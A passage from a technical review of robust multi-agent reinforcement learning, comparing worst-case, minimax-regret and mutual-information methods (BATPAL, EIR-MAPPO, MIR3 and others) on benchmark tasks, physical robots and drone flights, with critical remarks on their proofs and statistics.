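The last term is the same for every state and joint action, so it can't affect which action is best. If $W$ is the ordinary optimal value at the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, then $V=W+k$ solves the equation, with the constant $k=\gamma\rho\min W/(1-\gamma)$. The robust-optimal policy is therefore the ordinary optimum for a smaller discount factor. Qu and colleagues' training target is the case where the worst state has value zero, so $k=0$.

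If agents have separate rewards, each agent's equation has its own constant, and the robust equilibria are the ordinary equilibria of a game in which agents discount future rewards more heavily. Jiao and Li use a fixed number of steps and no discounting. In their version, a reward $h$ steps ahead is multiplied by $(1-\rho)^h$.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.05$, the discount factor falls to 0.9405 and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, falls from 100 steps to about 17. Suppose a drone can deliver to a near target for 10 points after 5 steps or to a far one for 20 points after 30 steps, and the mission then ends:

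| Discount factor | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (ordinary) | 9.51 | 14.79 |
| 0.9405 (robust) | 7.36 | 3.18 |

The robust drone flies to the near target. If nothing goes wrong, it earns 5.28 points less than it could have, a loss of 36 per cent. The near target is the right choice if each step really has a 5 per cent chance of a failure that ends the mission, but the far target is better if that chance is below about 1.8 per cent.

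*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) advises testing such a policy with the original discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9405, the near target looks like the better choice, so the test would not show what the policy loses.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence for a single agent and treats it as evidence that the contamination set has limited applicability. That seems fair, because the only defence against failures that strike regardless of what the team does is to collect rewards sooner. Training against this set gives drones no reason to fly further apart in case of a gust. The equivalence depends on nature being able to send the team from any state to any other. With a total-variation set, the damage depends on where each action leads, so robust training can also change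 the route.

### Scores without an attack

Deep methods rarely allow such an exact account, so their cost has to come from tests. Kazari and Dán ran all their teams without an attacker as well as with one. The StarCraft figures are win rates in per cent, and the others are rewards on the rescaled range from 0 to 100:

| Task | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | Gen. Maxmin | RAP | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
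| Foraging | 97 | 59 | 79 | 71 | 100 |
| Spread | 99 | 97 | 94 | 57 | 100 |
| 2s3z | 96 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 98 |
| MMM | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In foraging, all three robust baselines score much lower than MAPPO, but the rescaling exaggerates the gap because a score of zero stands for a raw reward of 0.40. EIR-MAPPO earns a raw reward of about 0.60 and MAPPO about 0.73, so robust training lowers the reward by 18 per cent, rather than the 39 per cent calculated from the rescaled scores in the table. The raw loss is 12 per cent for RAP and 8 per cent for Generalized Maxmin. RAP also does badly in Spread, with a reward of about −108 compared with −48 for MAPPO.

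Worst-case training seems to hardly reduce performance in StarCraft when nothing goes wrong, but win rates near 100 per cent can't reveal much. A team that wins with one marine left gets the same score as a team that loses nobody. On a harder battle, 1c3s5z, EIR-MAPPO and Generalized Maxmin win 90 per cent of games without an attack, while RAP wins 98 per cent and BATPAL 100 per cent. Differences are easier to see in foraging, where several agents must collect food together, so a team that has learned to distrust its members may pass up food it could have collected.

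EIR-MAPPO's poor foraging score conflicts with the results of Li, Guo and colleagues, who found no such drop in performance in their own foraging task. The drop may therefore depend more on the task and its settings than on the method.

Without an attack, BATPAL shows no loss in any of the four tasks, although most of its training episodes contain an attacker. Its belief about who is compromised explains part of this. When Kazari and Dán removed the belief, the no-attack score in Spread fell from 100 to 81, because the team then had to use a single policy for both normal and hijacked teammates. In 2s3z the score fell by only two points. A belief doesn't guarantee a small loss, since EIR-MAPPO also has one and still loses performance when there is no attack.

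The methods in earlier sections vary as widely. WALL and Ahmed's robust path finders lost little or no performance when there was no attack, while R-MADDPG did far worse than MADDPG in keep-away when rewards were accurate.

### When an adversary improves ordinary performance

Pinto and colleagues claimed in 2017 that RARL outperforms ordinary training even when no adversary is present. In tests without a disturbance, the average RARL policy earned a higher reward than ordinary training did on all four tasks they plotted. They left out the fifth, a pendulum, because it was easy and both methods did equally well.

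The *best* RARL policies had no such consistent lead, so the adversary seems to have made bad runs rarer without improving the good ones. Pinto and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as two-legged walking, only a small fraction of runs produces a stable gait. On the hopper, RARL's results also varied much less from run to run.

An adversary could make training more reliable by improving exploration. Pinto and colleagues compare their adversary to hard-example mining, in which a learner practises mostly on the cases it gets wrong. A drone that rarely tips over has few chances to learn how to recover, and an adversary that keeps tipping it over gives it more.

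Regularisation is another possible reason. A policy that has to work under disturbances can't rely on one exact sequence of movements. The smoothness penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which involves no disturbances, also raised undisturbed performance on several tasks. A shorter horizon can help too when a learner has limited data, because a problem with an effective horizon of 17 steps is easier to solve than one with a horizon of 100.

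All of these explanations imply that ordinary training had not reached the best nominal policy, so a less demanding remedy, such as the better training settings that Li, Mao and colleagues looked for, might have closed the gap. RARL also collects separate episodes to train its adversary, so it uses more simulation than ordinary training when the two are compared at equal numbers of policy updates.

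### Minimising regret

The worst-case objective puts no limit on the nominal cost. It would accept any loss in calm air for a slightly higher minimum. An alternative is to compare each policy with the best possible one under the same perturbation. The difference is the policy's *regret*,

$$R(\pi;u)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';u)-J(\pi;u),$$

and *minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. Without a perturbation, regret is exactly the cost $C(\pi)$. If the set contains the nominal model, the largest regret is therefore also a ceiling on the cost.

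Minimax regret also remains useful when some disturbance defeats every policy. In the first drone example, policies A and B had the same worst case because no drone could fly in the storm. Every policy has zero regret in the storm, so including it doesn't change any policy's largest regret. If A and B are the only choices, A's largest regret is 25, in the gust (10 against B's 35), and B's is 10, in still air (40 against A's 50), so minimax regret favors B with or without the storm.

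The worst-case objective and minimax regret often disagree. In the payoff table, P4, the most cautious policy, is the best policy under the worst-case objective when both kinds of noise are possible. But its largest regret is 4, which occurs without noise, and P1, the ordinary policy, has the same largest regret under action noise, so minimax regret ranks the two equally.

We can roughly estimate regret in Kazari and Dán's experiments by comparing each method with their informed team, which knew the attacker it was facing. In foraging, the largest shortfall from the informed team across the ten attackers and the no-attack case is 30 points for BATPAL, 44 for Generalized Maxmin, 56 for ordinary MAPPO, 59 for RAP and 62 for EIR-MAPPO. By this measure, RAP and EIR-MAPPO do worse than ordinary MAPPO, which has no robust training.

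### Teammates who have never met

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested both criteria on a related problem, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never trained with. The uncertainty set is a finite list of scenarios. In each scenario, copies of the agent fill some places in the team and fixed partners fill the rest, except for one scenario that consists only of copies.

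The algorithm keeps a probability for every scenario. In each round, it adjusts the policy to raise the average return under these probabilities. It then shifts probability towards the scenarios where the policy's return is lowest or its regret is highest, depending on the criterion. For comparison, Villin and colleagues also trained a policy on all scenarios with equal weight. This problem has no single nominal model, so the average over the training scenarios takes its place.

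The first task was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 4 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the partner gets nothing. The second task was a cooking game in which two players with a limited view share a kitchen. The last column shows the average return with partners not used in training. The cooking scores include standard errors over three runs.

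| Task and criterion | Average | Lowest | Largest regret | Average, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 |
| Dilemma, minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 |
| Dilemma, worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Cooking, equal weights | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 357.6 ± 16.1 | 151.4 ± 19.5 |
| Cooking, minimax regret | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 230.7 ± 28.2 | 172.2 ± 15.4 |
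| Cooking, worst case | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 266.0 ± 7.9 | 195.7 ± 6.2 |

In the dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could compute everything exactly, each method scores best on the measure it optimises. Worst-case training lowers the average return on the training scenarios by 10 per cent, and minimax regret lowers it by about 4 per cent. The worst-case policy mostly defects, which secures 3 points against a partner who always defects. But two copies that defect throughout earn 3 points each when they could have earned 12, which would account for the regret of 9.

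Part of that loss was avoidable. The worst-case probabilities settled on the pure defector, so the policy rarely met a cooperative partner and didn't learn how to respond to one. Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could have the same worst-case return and do better with other partners. The worst-case objective scores the two equally, so a designer could break such ties by nominal return without losing robustness.

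In the cooking experiments, training with equal weights produced the lowest average score of the three methods, even though it optimizes the average directly. It can't have found the best policy for that objective, since the worst-case policy has a higher average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting probabilities acted as a curriculum, giving the learner more practice where it was weak. In one of the two kitchens, the policy trained with equal weights never learned to handle at least one scenario, and its lowest score stayed near zero. Pinto and colleagues reported the same kind of gain from worst-case training, but with forces instead of partners.

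Minimax regret did worse than the worst-case criterion on most measures in the cooking game. One possible reason is that calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return in every scenario, which Villin and colleagues could only estimate.

### Computing time

Those estimates also require a lot of training. Villin and colleagues trained a separate policy for 10 million steps on each scenario. Each kitchen had 11 scenarios, one for each of the ten partners and one in which the policy plays with a copy of itself, so the estimates took 110 million steps per kitchen. The robust policy itself took at most 40 million. With teams of five, the same ten partners would give 1,001 scenarios.

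Training against learned attackers avoids this expense but still takes much longer than ordinary training. Kazari and Dán measured training time as a multiple of the time MAPPO needed to converge without an attacker:

| Task | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | Gen. Maxmin | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.44 |
| 2s3z | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.83 |
| MMM | 3.16 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.53 |
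| Spread | 3.28 | 3.54 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

Most of the extra time comes from having a learned attacker, and BATPAL's severity bands add comparatively little. But the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed standard grows with the number of bands, roughly in proportion in 2s3z and more slowly in the other tasks.

Methods that keep the adversary inside the critic's calculations, such as ROMAX, add far less, and training with a smaller discount factor adds nothing.

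Once training ends, the adversary is no longer needed, and most robust policies run as fast as ordinary ones. But BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO also have to run a belief network during the mission, and for its proof to apply, Ahmed's path finder would need a vote before every move.

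## Trials on physical robots and in drone simulators

None of the tests described so far used a real robot, and most of the worst-case methods took much longer to train because they also trained an attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MIR3, a method that trains a team without an attacker, and compares it with worst-case methods in simulation and on ten physical robots.

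### A penalty on reacting to others

In a team of ten robots, an attacker could control any of 1,023 groups. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that methods such as M3DDPG and ROMAX, which treat every teammate as hostile, make a team too pessimistic. Training against each group separately gives the team too little practice against any of them. MIR3 instead discourages robots from reacting strongly to what they observe. A hijacked robot can affect the others only through what they observe, so a team that reacts less is harder to mislead.

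The penalty is the *mutual information* between the team's histories $h$ and its actions $a$:

$$I(h;a)=H(a)-H(a\mid h).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term measures how varied the actions are overall, and the second measures how varied they remain once the history is known. If a drone turns left after half of its histories and right after the other half, the mutual information between its history and its action is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it always turns left, or chooses its direction by tossing a coin, the mutual information is zero.

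Training replaces the reward $r_t$ with $r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)$ and otherwise follows the base algorithm. With $\lambda=0.0005$, a value used in StarCraft, the drone that turns left half the time is penalized by about 0.00035 per step. Unlike ERNIE's smoothness penalty, this one applies whenever actions depend on the history, even if that dependence is useful.

Because the exact value is hard to compute, a separate network estimates an upper bound. To save time, Li, Xu and colleagues replace the histories with the current state and say the result is still an upper bound. In general it isn't, because the state influences an action only through the history the robot has observed, and so can't carry more information about the action than that history does.

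### What the lower bound supports

The stated objective, $J(\pi)$, adds the team's return without an attack to its worst-case return averaged over the possible groups of attackers. Both parts also include an entropy bonus. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation covers only episodes without an attack. On this basis, they say that MIR3 maximises a lower bound on robustness. The proof has three steps:

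1. It assumes that defenders choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, and attackers with probability proportional to $e^{-Q}$. The logarithms of the two probabilities then differ only in sign and by a constant, so the proof can replace one policy with the other.
2. It assumes that all histories are equally likely under attack, averaged over the groups of attackers.
3. The remaining entropy terms combine into $-I(h;a)$.

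Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail in practice, and their tests with one or two attackers violate it. According to a 2023 preprint of the same title, the bound can also be loose.

A more basic weakness is that the bound gives no reason to prefer MIR3 to ordinary training. The proof drops the return under attack, which is valid only if that return isn't negative, and relies on the logarithm of a probability never being positive. Under these two conditions, the whole attacked part of $J$ is at least zero, so $J$ is at least the ordinary return $\sum_t\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. This simpler bound is at least as high as MIR3's because mutual information is never negative. The case for the penalty therefore depends on experiments, as it does for BATPAL's severity bands. With continuous actions, as in the robot task, the proof can fail because a probability density can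 exceed 1.

### StarCraft and simulated swarms

Li, Xu and colleagues added MIR3 to MADDPG and QMIX and tested it on six StarCraft battles. They compared it with M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q, which trains with one or more agents acting as adversaries. They trained each method five times, then froze the teams' policies and trained a new attacker against each agent in turn. One hijacked agent made the battles unwinnable, so they gave each team an extra agent.

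MIR3 was the most robust method across the six battles with both base algorithms, and it kept its ordinary performance. In the battle of four marines against three, MADDPG agents followed the hijacked marine forward without attacking and died. The teams given worst-case training mostly ignored it but no longer concentrated their fire, while MIR3's agents ignored it and still fired on the same target. In a larger battle of nine against eight, MIR3's agents also sometimes failed to pick the same target, according to the preprint.

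These attackers had full control of an agent, while some of the alternative methods had been trained against much weaker attacks. The preprint reports that M3DDPG used a perturbation of 0.003 in StarCraft, the largest that still allowed the team to learn to cooperate. It also reports that the worst-case methods did well against the adversaries used in their own training but failed against the new ones. MIR3 had no such adversary to overfit to. However, Li, Xu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ after comparing scores in one of the test battles, apparently including scores under attack. When $\lambda$ was above 0.0005, performance collapsed both with and without attacks.

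In a separate test, Li, Xu and colleagues ran two battles with disturbances that no method had been trained against: noise in every agent's observations, agents repeating their previous action 30 per cent of the time, or a more skilled enemy. MIR3 performed best. The worst-case methods did only slightly better than MADDPG, which is further evidence that robustness to a modelled attack carries over only weakly to other disturbances.

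Li, Xu and colleagues also simulated quadrotors in two tasks, one with a shared fixed goal and one that set two swarms against each other. With one or two hijacked drones, MIR3 was again the most robust. EIR-MAPPO also did well. They report that it identified the hijacked drones accurately but had not trained enough on each possible group of them to respond well. The quadrotor tests did not include wind, jamming or lost links.

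The preprint gives these training times, in seconds per epoch:

| Method | StarCraft, four against three | Gathering, ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.28 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 1.57 ± 0.12 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 2.16 ± 0.29 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 2.43 ± 0.29 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 ± 0.14 | 2.82 ± 0.40 |

The differences in StarCraft are small compared with the variation, but those with ten robots are clear. With ten robots, ROMAX takes 4.6 times as long as MADDPG, although Sun and colleagues measured an overhead of only 8 per cent in their own tasks. Hostile actions inside the critic can therefore add a lot of computing time. MIR3's overhead also varies, and reached 55 per cent in the battle of nine against eight.

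### Ten robots in an arena

Li, Xu and colleagues ran their physical trial with ten e-puck2s, small wheeled robots, in an indoor arena two metres square. The robots had to gather in one place while one of them followed an attacker's policy. The team transferred the defending and attacking policies from simulation to the robots unchanged. The robots also had to cope with inaccurate positions, imperfect motors and friction that differed from that in the simulation.

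Each of the seven methods ran ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3's average reward was 14.29 per cent higher than the best alternative's. Its robots gathered without being drawn away by the attacker, while MADDPG's robots failed to gather.

The five methods that train against hostile disturbances (M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE, ROM-Q and EIR-MAPPO) did substantially better than MADDPG, though the attacker still misled one or more of their robots. This result is more relevant to worst-case training than MIR3's lead, because it is direct evidence that such training can help a team of real robots when one of them is hijacked.

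Ten runs can reveal a large difference between methods but leave much uncertainty about a small one. If two methods vary equally from run to run, the difference between their averages must exceed about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A lead of 14.29 per cent is therefore significant only if the standard deviation is below about 15 per cent of the weaker method's average. Ten runs are also too few to show that failures are rare, since ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. Repeated runs of one trained policy also don't show how much the result would change if the policy were trained again.

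The attacker learned in simulation, so its behaviour may not have been the most harmful possible in the physical trials. Behaviour did change between the two settings, since MIR3's robots chased a fleeing attacker in simulation but never did so in the physical trials. The preprint attributes this to collisions, different physics and inaccurate sensing and movement.

The trial covers one task and one kind of attack. Wheeled robots can stop safely or bump into each other at low speed, but a drone that hesitates or touches another may crash. According to the preprint, worst-case training may work better than MIR3 when a team faces only one or a few known threats.

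### Worst-case training for single drones

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) uses RARL to train a small simulated aircraft to follow a path. The adversary changes six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments. The limits on the size and rate of these changes come from flight data. The rate limit prevents an error from flipping from one extreme to the other between steps 0.04 seconds apart, which a rectangular uncertainty set would allow.

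The simulator also includes random sensor noise, gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second. Marquis and colleagues report that training against the adversary produced a more robust controller than training with random changes to the aerodynamic model. The tests also varied the aerodynamics, so this result is evidence of robustness to the kind of disturbance used in training.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (2021) tests whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another. During training, an adversary chose the quadcopter's action with probability 0.1. The tests instead changed the drone's internal and external parameters. The robust policy received higher rewards than an ordinary one, even without any disturbance. Raising the adversary's probability above 0.1 made training difficult.

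An adversary may be unnecessary if the main danger is wind. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained policies under five wind models, ranging from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere, and tested each policy under all five. The choice of training wind made little difference, though training on simple random gusts ranked first in every test. A conventional controller, tuned once, never crashed. Huang concludes that robustness depended on how much control the motors could exert rather than on the realism of the wind. None of the five wind models involved an adversary, but worst-case training for wind should have to beat these results.

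*ARMOR* (2025) compares RARL with a teacher-student method of preparing a drone for physical attacks. The teacher policy learns with privileged information about the attack, and the student policy then learns to act without it. Both policies learned about twice as fast as the RARL policy, but learning speed doesn't show which method is more robust in flight.

There is less evidence from flights under attack. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) describes flights of a learned controller on one real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. It compares a flight without an attack to one with both an "optimal attack" and a countermeasure, so it can't separate the harm done by the attack from the benefit of the countermeasure.

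### Several drones in real flight

None of the multi-drone flight tests described here used minimax training, though such a test may exist. In the closest one, from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four quadrotors at up to 22 metres per second. The drones trained in simulation against a varied pool of opponents, including earlier versions of themselves. This resembles RAP's use of several adversaries, but the opponents try to win the race rather than minimise another drone's return.

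The table shows the average share of a three-lap race that pilots completed before a collision. Each race counts as one trial per pilot, so the number of races can be calculated from the number of trials.

| Pilots | Races | Learned policy | Human champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two learned | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three learned | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four learned | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One learned, one human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
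| Three learned, one human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

The human pilot was not part of the training, so the last two rows are evidence that the policy can cope with an unfamiliar opponent. Each row covers only three to five races, which is too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, so the races provide little evidence about how the policy would perform with unreliable position sensors.

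Geles and colleagues ran another 64,000 races in simulation. Policies that had trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds per lap but crashed in most races. The policy trained against varied opponents took 4.96 seconds and completed more of its races than any other. Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but when copies of just one of their policies raced, completion fell to about 60 per cent because the policies had adapted to their training partners. The policy trained against varied opponents had trained with four drones, and its completion fell to 56 per cent with eight.

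Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, raced two real Crazyflies. Policies trained to beat an opponent transferred to the real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the track. The two kinds of policy differed in both their reward and whether they trained against an opponent, so the opponent may not explain all of the improvement. *HOLA-Drone* (2024) reports that when real Crazyflies cooperated to pursue a target, its method worked better with unfamiliar partners than the alternatives it tested.

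Domain randomisation has also worked in real flight. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), one network trained on randomised drone models flew two sizes of racing quadcopter, with some loss of performance. Without randomisation, the transfer from simulation failed. The fastest policies took 1.6 seconds per lap in simulation and 1.9 seconds in real flight.
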